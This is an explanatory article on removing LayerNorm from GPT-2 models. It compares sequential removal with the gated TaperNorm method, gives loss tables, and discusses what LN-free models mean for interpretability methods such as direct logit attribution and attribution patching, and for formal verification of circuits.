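Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation just before the final LayerNorm for the token at position $s$ of sequence $b$. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average over all tokens in the batch except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$, which ranges from 0.1 for the small model down to 0.01 for XL. Suppose a sequence has standard deviations of 30, 10, 9 and 11. The target is 10, the squared deviations are 400, 0, 1 and 1, and almost all of the penalty comes from the first token. Training then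 shrinks that token's vector until a single scale works for every token.

This made the separate scales unnecessary, which avoided a problem with removing them. According to the forum post, a bug in the original code meant that it did not apply the first-token scale correctly. After the team fixed the bug, freezing went more smoothly, but dropping the separate scale at the end almost always caused a spike that the model did not recover from. The team's final schedules omit this step.

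The schedules are also much faster. For GPT-2 small, the removals all happen between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run that takes an hour and a half on one graphics card. For XL, they happen between steps 50 and 722 of an 800-step run that takes 26 hours, compared with 14 hours for its control. XL has about twelve times as many parameters as the small model but needed only 2.6 times as many tokens, around 410 million. The team acknowledges that four model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

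The table gives the losses on OpenWebText and on a version of The Pile filtered to exclude texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText: control | OpenWebText: LN-free | Filtered Pile: original | Filtered Pile: control | Filtered Pile: LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
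| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the LN-free models have a loss between 0.014 and 0.067 higher than their controls. On the filtered Pile, the original models do best, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText made even the controls slightly worse at other text. For GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning alone raised the loss by 0.073, and removing LayerNorm raised it by only another 0.009. The comparison with the control shows what LayerNorm contributes, while the larger difference from the original is more relevant to someone who wants a stand-in for the original GPT-2.

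Baroni and colleagues expected longer training to close the gap to the controls, but the gap stayed roughly constant. They concluded that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit that fine-tuning cannot replace. The 2025 paper nevertheless claimed that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 ICLR version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only what the evidence supports, that these particular models can perform comparably without LayerNorm.

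On the unfiltered Pile, the LN-free XL model has a mean loss of 130, against 2.47 for its control. Three sequences out of 10,000 cause the whole difference, and the model's median loss per token is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. In each of the three, the loss starts to climb when a character such as a tab or a page break follows a line break, a combination missing from the fine-tuning data. It reaches as high as five million on single tokens, and must average about 400,000 per token over the three sequences to pull the overall mean up to 130.

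Removal also remains unreliable. The largest jumps in loss come from removing the LayerNorms before the MLP blocks, but most failed runs break down while LayerNorm is being removed from the attention values. The gradients can grow over several steps, or the model can break in a single step. The team attributes these failures to a mismatch between the frozen scale and the actual standard deviation. Larger batches, a tuned learning rate and restarting from saved checkpoints helped. In some runs they could freeze all the MLP LayerNorms at once, and likewise those for the queries and keys, but they always had to leave gaps between removals for the values.

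### Fading out every layer together

Heimersheim had suggested blending each LayerNorm gradually into its frozen version, but he explored the idea only briefly. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, built their method, TaperNorm, on this kind of blending. For GPT-2, each layer computes

$$y = \beta + g\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + (1 - g)\,c\,(x - \mu) \odot \tilde\gamma$$

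All the layers being removed share one gate, $g$. At $g = 1$, each is an ordinary LayerNorm, and at $g = 0$, each is a linear map with a constant shift, which can be folded. For the example input (2, 4, 6, 8), with $c = 1/2.24$ and both learned scales at 1, doubling the input leaves the output unchanged when $g$ is 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when $g$ is 0.5, and doubles it when $g$ is 0. Since $g$ falls smoothly, no layer changes abruptly, and the layers don't have to be removed in any particular order.

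The constant $c$ serves as $1/\bar\sigma$. Kanavalau and colleagues set it to the value that minimizes the squared difference between the two branches just before $g$ starts to fall. If $\gamma$ is 1 everywhere, $c$ is the mean of $\sigma$ divided by the mean of $\sigma^2$. For two tokens with standard deviations of 2 and 4, $c$ is 3/10, slightly below 1/3, the reciprocal of the average standard deviation, because the larger vector has more weight in the fit. The scale $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of $\gamma$ and changes during training.

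They tested one variant that keeps the final LayerNorm and one that removes every LayerNorm. The table shows how much higher each model's OpenWebText loss is than that of the control from Baroni and colleagues.

| Model | Sequential removal (Baroni and colleagues) | Gate, final LayerNorm kept | Gate, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | +0.046 | +0.056 |
| Medium | +0.025 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
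| Large | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| XL | +0.025 | +0.035 | +0.051 |

Among the models with no LayerNorm, the gate did better on Small and Large and worse on Medium and XL. Kanavalau and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated GPT-2 runs, so differences this small don't show which method is better. The gate's practical advantage is simplicity, since one curve for $g$ replaces a schedule of up to 145 separate removals.

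### Why the final LayerNorm is different

A final LayerNorm makes the logits independent of the length of the last residual stream vector, so making that vector longer doesn't lower the loss. Without the final LayerNorm, doubling the vector doubles every logit (ignoring constant shifts), which often lowers the cross-entropy loss.

Take a model with only two possible next tokens, where the correct one is ahead by 2 logits. The loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits widens the lead to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0003. The model has learned nothing new about the text, yet its loss keeps falling. In general, if training multiplies all the logits $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$, the loss for correct token $y$ changes at the rate

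$$\left.\frac{d\ell}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

This is the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities, minus the correct token's logit. It is negative whenever the correct token has the highest logit, so scaling up the logits then lowers the loss. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth "logit chasing". But scaling up a wrong prediction raises the loss. If the correct token is 2 logits behind, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. The proof therefore covers only tokens that the model already predicts correctly, and experiments are needed to determine whether the logits grow overall.

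In small models trained on simple children's stories, the activation vectors did grow rapidly once the final normalisation was gone. Kanavalau and colleagues largely stopped this with an auxiliary loss that penalises each vector for departing from a fixed target size, recorded just before the gate starts to close. In Baroni and colleagues' method, the penalty's target changes with the tokens' standard deviations. If every token's standard deviation rises from 10 to 1,000, the target rises too and the penalty is still zero, so the penalty keeps tokens similar in size to one another without limiting how large they all become.

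With the fixed target, Kanavalau and colleagues could also remove normalisation while training the story models from scratch. The final loss rose by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent when they kept the last normalisation layer and by 0.8 to 1.8 per cent when they removed it too. These models had at most 30 million parameters.

The missing limit on size may also help explain the XL model's losses in the millions. A loss that large requires the correct token's logit to be millions below the highest one, which a final LayerNorm would normally prevent by keeping the last vector to a standard length. The XL model from which Kanavalau and colleagues removed every LayerNorm scored 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, with no sign of such extreme losses. However, the two methods differ in more than the target, and three sequences are little evidence.

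## What LayerNorm-free models improve, change and leave unsolved

LN-free models predict text slightly worse than ordinary ones, but they should be easier to analyse. Baroni and colleagues tested this with two common interpretability methods. Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact, but it did not make attribution patching more accurate.

### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

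A component's direct effect is the part of its influence on the logits that doesn't pass through any later component. To measure it, a researcher takes the final residual stream vector $r$, subtracts the component's output $c$, and compares the logits:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r - c)\,W_U$$

Here LN is the final LayerNorm and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last vector into logits. Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a shortcut that keeps the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ from the ordinary run and applies it to $c$ alone:

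$$\text{DLA}(c) = \left(\gamma \odot \frac{c - \mu_c}{\sigma_r}\right) W_U$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the entries of $c$. The constant shift $\beta$ belongs to no single component, so it drops out. One run of the model is enough to compute DLA for every component.

The two quantities differ because subtracting $c$ also changes the standard deviation. In the earlier example, the stream is (2, 4, 6, 8), and one attention head contributed (−1, 0, 0, 1) of it. If the logit of "Rome" is the fourth entry after LayerNorm, DLA attributes 1/2.24, or 0.45, of that logit to the head. Without the head, the stream is (3, 4, 6, 7), and its standard deviation is 1.58. The logit is then 1.26, compared with 1.34 when the head is present, so the direct effect is 0.08. Removing the head's contribution lowers the logit by 0.45, but dividing the rest of the stream by a smaller standard deviation raises it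 by 0.37.

A commenter on Heimersheim's forum post, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), noted that the final LayerNorm contributes to self-repair, a model's tendency to compensate for a disabled component. A single head in GPT-2 small makes up far less of the residual stream than in this example, but the change in $\sigma$ rescales everything else, so the error can still be large compared with the head's own effect.

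With a frozen scale $\bar\sigma$, everything except $c$ cancels:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \left(\gamma \odot \frac{(r - \mu_r) - (r - c - \mu_{r-c})}{\bar\sigma}\right) W_U = \left(\gamma \odot \frac{c - \mu_c}{\bar\sigma}\right) W_U = \text{DLA}(c)$$

Baroni and colleagues computed DLA and the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile, using the logit of the correct next token. They defined the error as the average gap between the two, divided by the average size of the direct effect. It was 49 per cent for the original model (95% confidence interval 30 to 66), 58 per cent for the fine-tuned control (39 to 75) and 0 for the LN-free model.

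The zero follows from the algebra, so the test mainly confirms that the model and the code work as intended. The 49 per cent figure is more informative because researchers routinely use DLA on ordinary models. It may not apply to logit differences, because rescaling changes the difference between two similar logits less than it changes the logits themselves. In any model, DLA measures only direct effects, so it misses any influence a head has through later heads or MLP blocks.

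### Attribution patching does not improve

Attribution patching estimates the results of all the patches from just two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. If $f(a)$ is the metric in the corrupted run as a function of some activation $a$, the estimate is

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx \nabla f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

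This is a first-order approximation. It treats the slope of the metric at the corrupted activation as constant up to the clean activation. It would be exact if everything after the patch were linear.

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the errors. Lengthening or shortening its input vector doesn't change the output, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Suppose a simplified normalisation layer just divides a vector by its length. The corrupted vector is (10, 0), the clean one is (0, 10), and the metric is the second output minus the first. Replacing the corrupted vector with the clean one raises the metric from −1 to 1, a change of 2. The gradient at the corrupted vector accounts for the increase in the second entry but not the decrease in the first, which lies along the vector itself. The gradient-based estimate is then 1, half the true change. If the layer always divided by 10, the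 estimate would be correct.

Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 "John and Mary" prompts with varied names, places and objects. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching works especially badly in ordinary models, and measured normalised logit difference. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors across token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's, so a positive score means removing LayerNorm helped. The average score was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, which is indistinguishable from no change.

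In their forum post, Baroni and colleagues conclude that the main limitation must be other non-linearities, such as those in the MLP blocks and the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. For instance, when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one name, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if the patch would move the head's attention to the other name.

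The test covers one task, one small model and one kind of patch. That patch replaces the whole residual stream, and a linear estimate is least likely to hold for such a large change, so LayerNorm could still matter more for patches to single heads. For now, researchers who use attribution patching on an LN-free model still have the same reason to confirm important results with activation patching.

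### What else changes inside the model

Removing LayerNorm also changes how the model works. The most detailed measurements are for GPT-2 medium:

| Measurement | Original | LN-free |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length of the first token's vector | about 3,600 | about 500 |
| Attention sink rate | 55.3% | 45.3% |
| Average entropy of the predictions | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| Expected calibration error | probably 0.019 | 0.034 |

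In the original model, attention in layer 3 lengthens the first token's residual stream vector from about 500 to 3,600, and the last layers shorten it again. LayerNorm removes the extra length before other components use the vector. A frozen scale would not remove it, but the LN-free model no longer produces the extra length. The auxiliary loss encourages this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without that loss, and Heimersheim had already seen it in GPT-2 small in 2024.

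Researchers had linked these long vectors to attention sinks, heads that give much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Baroni and colleagues count a head as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30 per cent of its attention. Removing LayerNorm reduced the share of such heads by less than a fifth, although it shortened the first token's vector to about a seventh of its previous length. Most sinks therefore don't depend on the long vector, and the model probably has some other way of favouring the first position.

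Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

An entropy of 2.86 is equivalent to an even choice among about 17 tokens, and an entropy of 2.53 is equivalent to an even choice among about 13. So the LN-free model is more confident, even though it predicts slightly worse. If a model's confidence matched its accuracy, its average entropy would be about equal to its loss. The LN-free model's entropy is below its loss on both OpenWebText (2.76) and the filtered Pile (2.64), which is a sign of overconfidence.

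Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives its top choice a probability of 70 per cent but is right only 66 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.04. The first version of the paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The figure is outside the interval, so it is probably a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error nearly doubled, rather than increasing eighteenfold as the printed figure implies. Baroni and colleagues compare the sink rate, entropy and calibration only with the original model's, not the fine-tuned control's, so fine-tuning itself may account for some of these changes.

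One cause of the overconfidence is that freezing the LayerNorm scale leaves GPT-2's "confidence neurons" with practically no effect. These neurons, in the last MLP block, write to the residual stream in directions that $W_U$ maps almost to zero. They can't favour one token over another, but they lengthen the vector, so the final LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. If the standard deviation doubles, a lead of 4 logits over a single rival shrinks to 2, and the probability of the leading token falls from 98 to 88 per cent.

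Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three confidence neurons in the original, the control and the LN-free model, and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences. This raised the loss in the original model but left it unchanged in the LN-free one. The effect was also much weaker in the control, which still has its LayerNorms, and they have no good explanation for that. The neurons don't fully explain the overconfidence either. Baroni and colleagues suspect that attention and MLP blocks also handle uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies.

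### Whether findings carry over to the original model

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim expected many of the LN-free model's mechanisms to be similar to GPT-2's, since he had trained it only briefly, but he also expected differences because the vector lengths and the loss had changed. The differences didn't bother him, because he wanted a substitute for GPT-2 that was almost as good and easier to interpret, not an exact copy. For that purpose, a circuit in the LN-free model is worth finding even if GPT-2 doesn't contain it.

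Faithfulness matters much more when the goal of removing LayerNorm from a commercial model is to understand that model. Heimersheim left open whether findings from the LayerNorm-free version would transfer to the original. His only encouraging evidence was indirect. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on its chat version, so fine-tuning seems to leave many features intact.

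Baroni and colleagues allow both uses but advise caution with the second. Their results are mixed. The three versions of GPT-2 small gave similar attribution patching results in every layer, but the confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium, though still identifiable, no longer do anything. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would be to find a circuit in the LN-free model and then patch the same components in the original. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested training the LN-free model to match the original's full next-token probabilities, which might at least keep their outputs closer together.

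LN-free models are also weak evidence about what LayerNorm does in ordinary models. Heimersheim argued in 2024 that their good performance supports the common practice of freezing the scale during analysis, which "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". But his models performed well with frozen scales only after fine-tuning. DLA freezes the scale in this way, and the later test found that its estimates were off by about half the true effect.

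The 2025 claim that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role" has a similar weakness, because a model can learn to do without a part it used to rely on, and the confidence neurons did rely on LayerNorm. The wording had already softened by September 2025, when the workshop abstract by Baroni and colleagues called LayerNorm "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in language modeling". The narrower claim in the ICLR paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, is compatible with LayerNorm having a real function in the original GPT-2. The conference slides list three open questions: whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and the Pythia family, why LN-free models are overconfident, and what makes removal unstable.

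### Who has used the models and the method

Most of the visible early uptake was practical. Under the 2024 post, users shared code for loading the model into TransformerLens and NNsight, two libraries for inspecting and editing activations, and Heimersheim added the code to the *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*. A researcher who replaces the LayerNorms in TransformerLens with layers that do nothing must also set the model's `normalization_type` to `None`. Otherwise, the library's function for applying LayerNorm to individual components gives wrong results, which particularly affects DLA.

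One commenter called the model "extremely useful" for tracing circuits between sparse autoencoder features, because many of the connections reduce to a linear map followed by a simple threshold. Heimersheim's paper mentions two projects using the models, by Giorgi Giglemiani and Jett Janiak, but cites only personal correspondence for them. Uptake appears modest, as the model card has shown as few as 24 downloads in a month. Other researchers, such as Kanavalau and colleagues, have worked on the removal method itself.

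In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani removed LayerNorm so that an automated solver could either prove a statement about a circuit or return a counterexample. LayerNorm is hard for a solver to handle because it contains a square root and a division that depend on the input. Somani first tried BandNorm, a replacement built from straight-line pieces, which raised the OpenWebText loss of a GPT-2-sized model by 0.184. In one retrained small model, the solver also couldn't determine whether small disturbances would change the answer, because for half of the inputs those disturbances could move BandNorm from one piece to another.

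Removing all 25 normalisation layers cost much less and turned this check into simple arithmetic. Without a final LayerNorm, each logit is a weighted sum of the last vector's entries plus a constant. Suppose the correct token leads by 3 logits, and its weights differ from its rival's by 1, −2 and 0.5. Changing every entry by up to 0.01 can then reduce the lead by at most 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 0.5), or 0.035, so the answer is safe. In general, if $m_t$ is the lead over token $t$ and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the two tokens' weights, the largest safe change is

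$$\rho = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{m_t}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences.

Attention remained an obstacle because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Somani therefore replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with short programs that choose tokens by identity and position. The resulting circuit has just three connections and decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote mark. The solver verified that the circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the answer, and that each connection is necessary. The answer also stays the same when every entry of the last vector changes by up to 0.01.

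These proofs apply to the modified circuit on those prompts, and Somani found a counterexample outside the set. They don't show that the original attention heads work like the programs. The original model still gave 1,256 correct answers out of 1,280 with both of the heads that Somani later replaced with programs disabled, so it had another way to produce them.

The circuit for a second task, choosing between square and curly closing brackets, was harder to isolate. The task takes much the same steps as the quotation task, but the only circuit that was right on all 512 new test prompts included all 144 attention heads. Removing LayerNorm makes a circuit easier to check, but doesn't ensure that the model has a small one.
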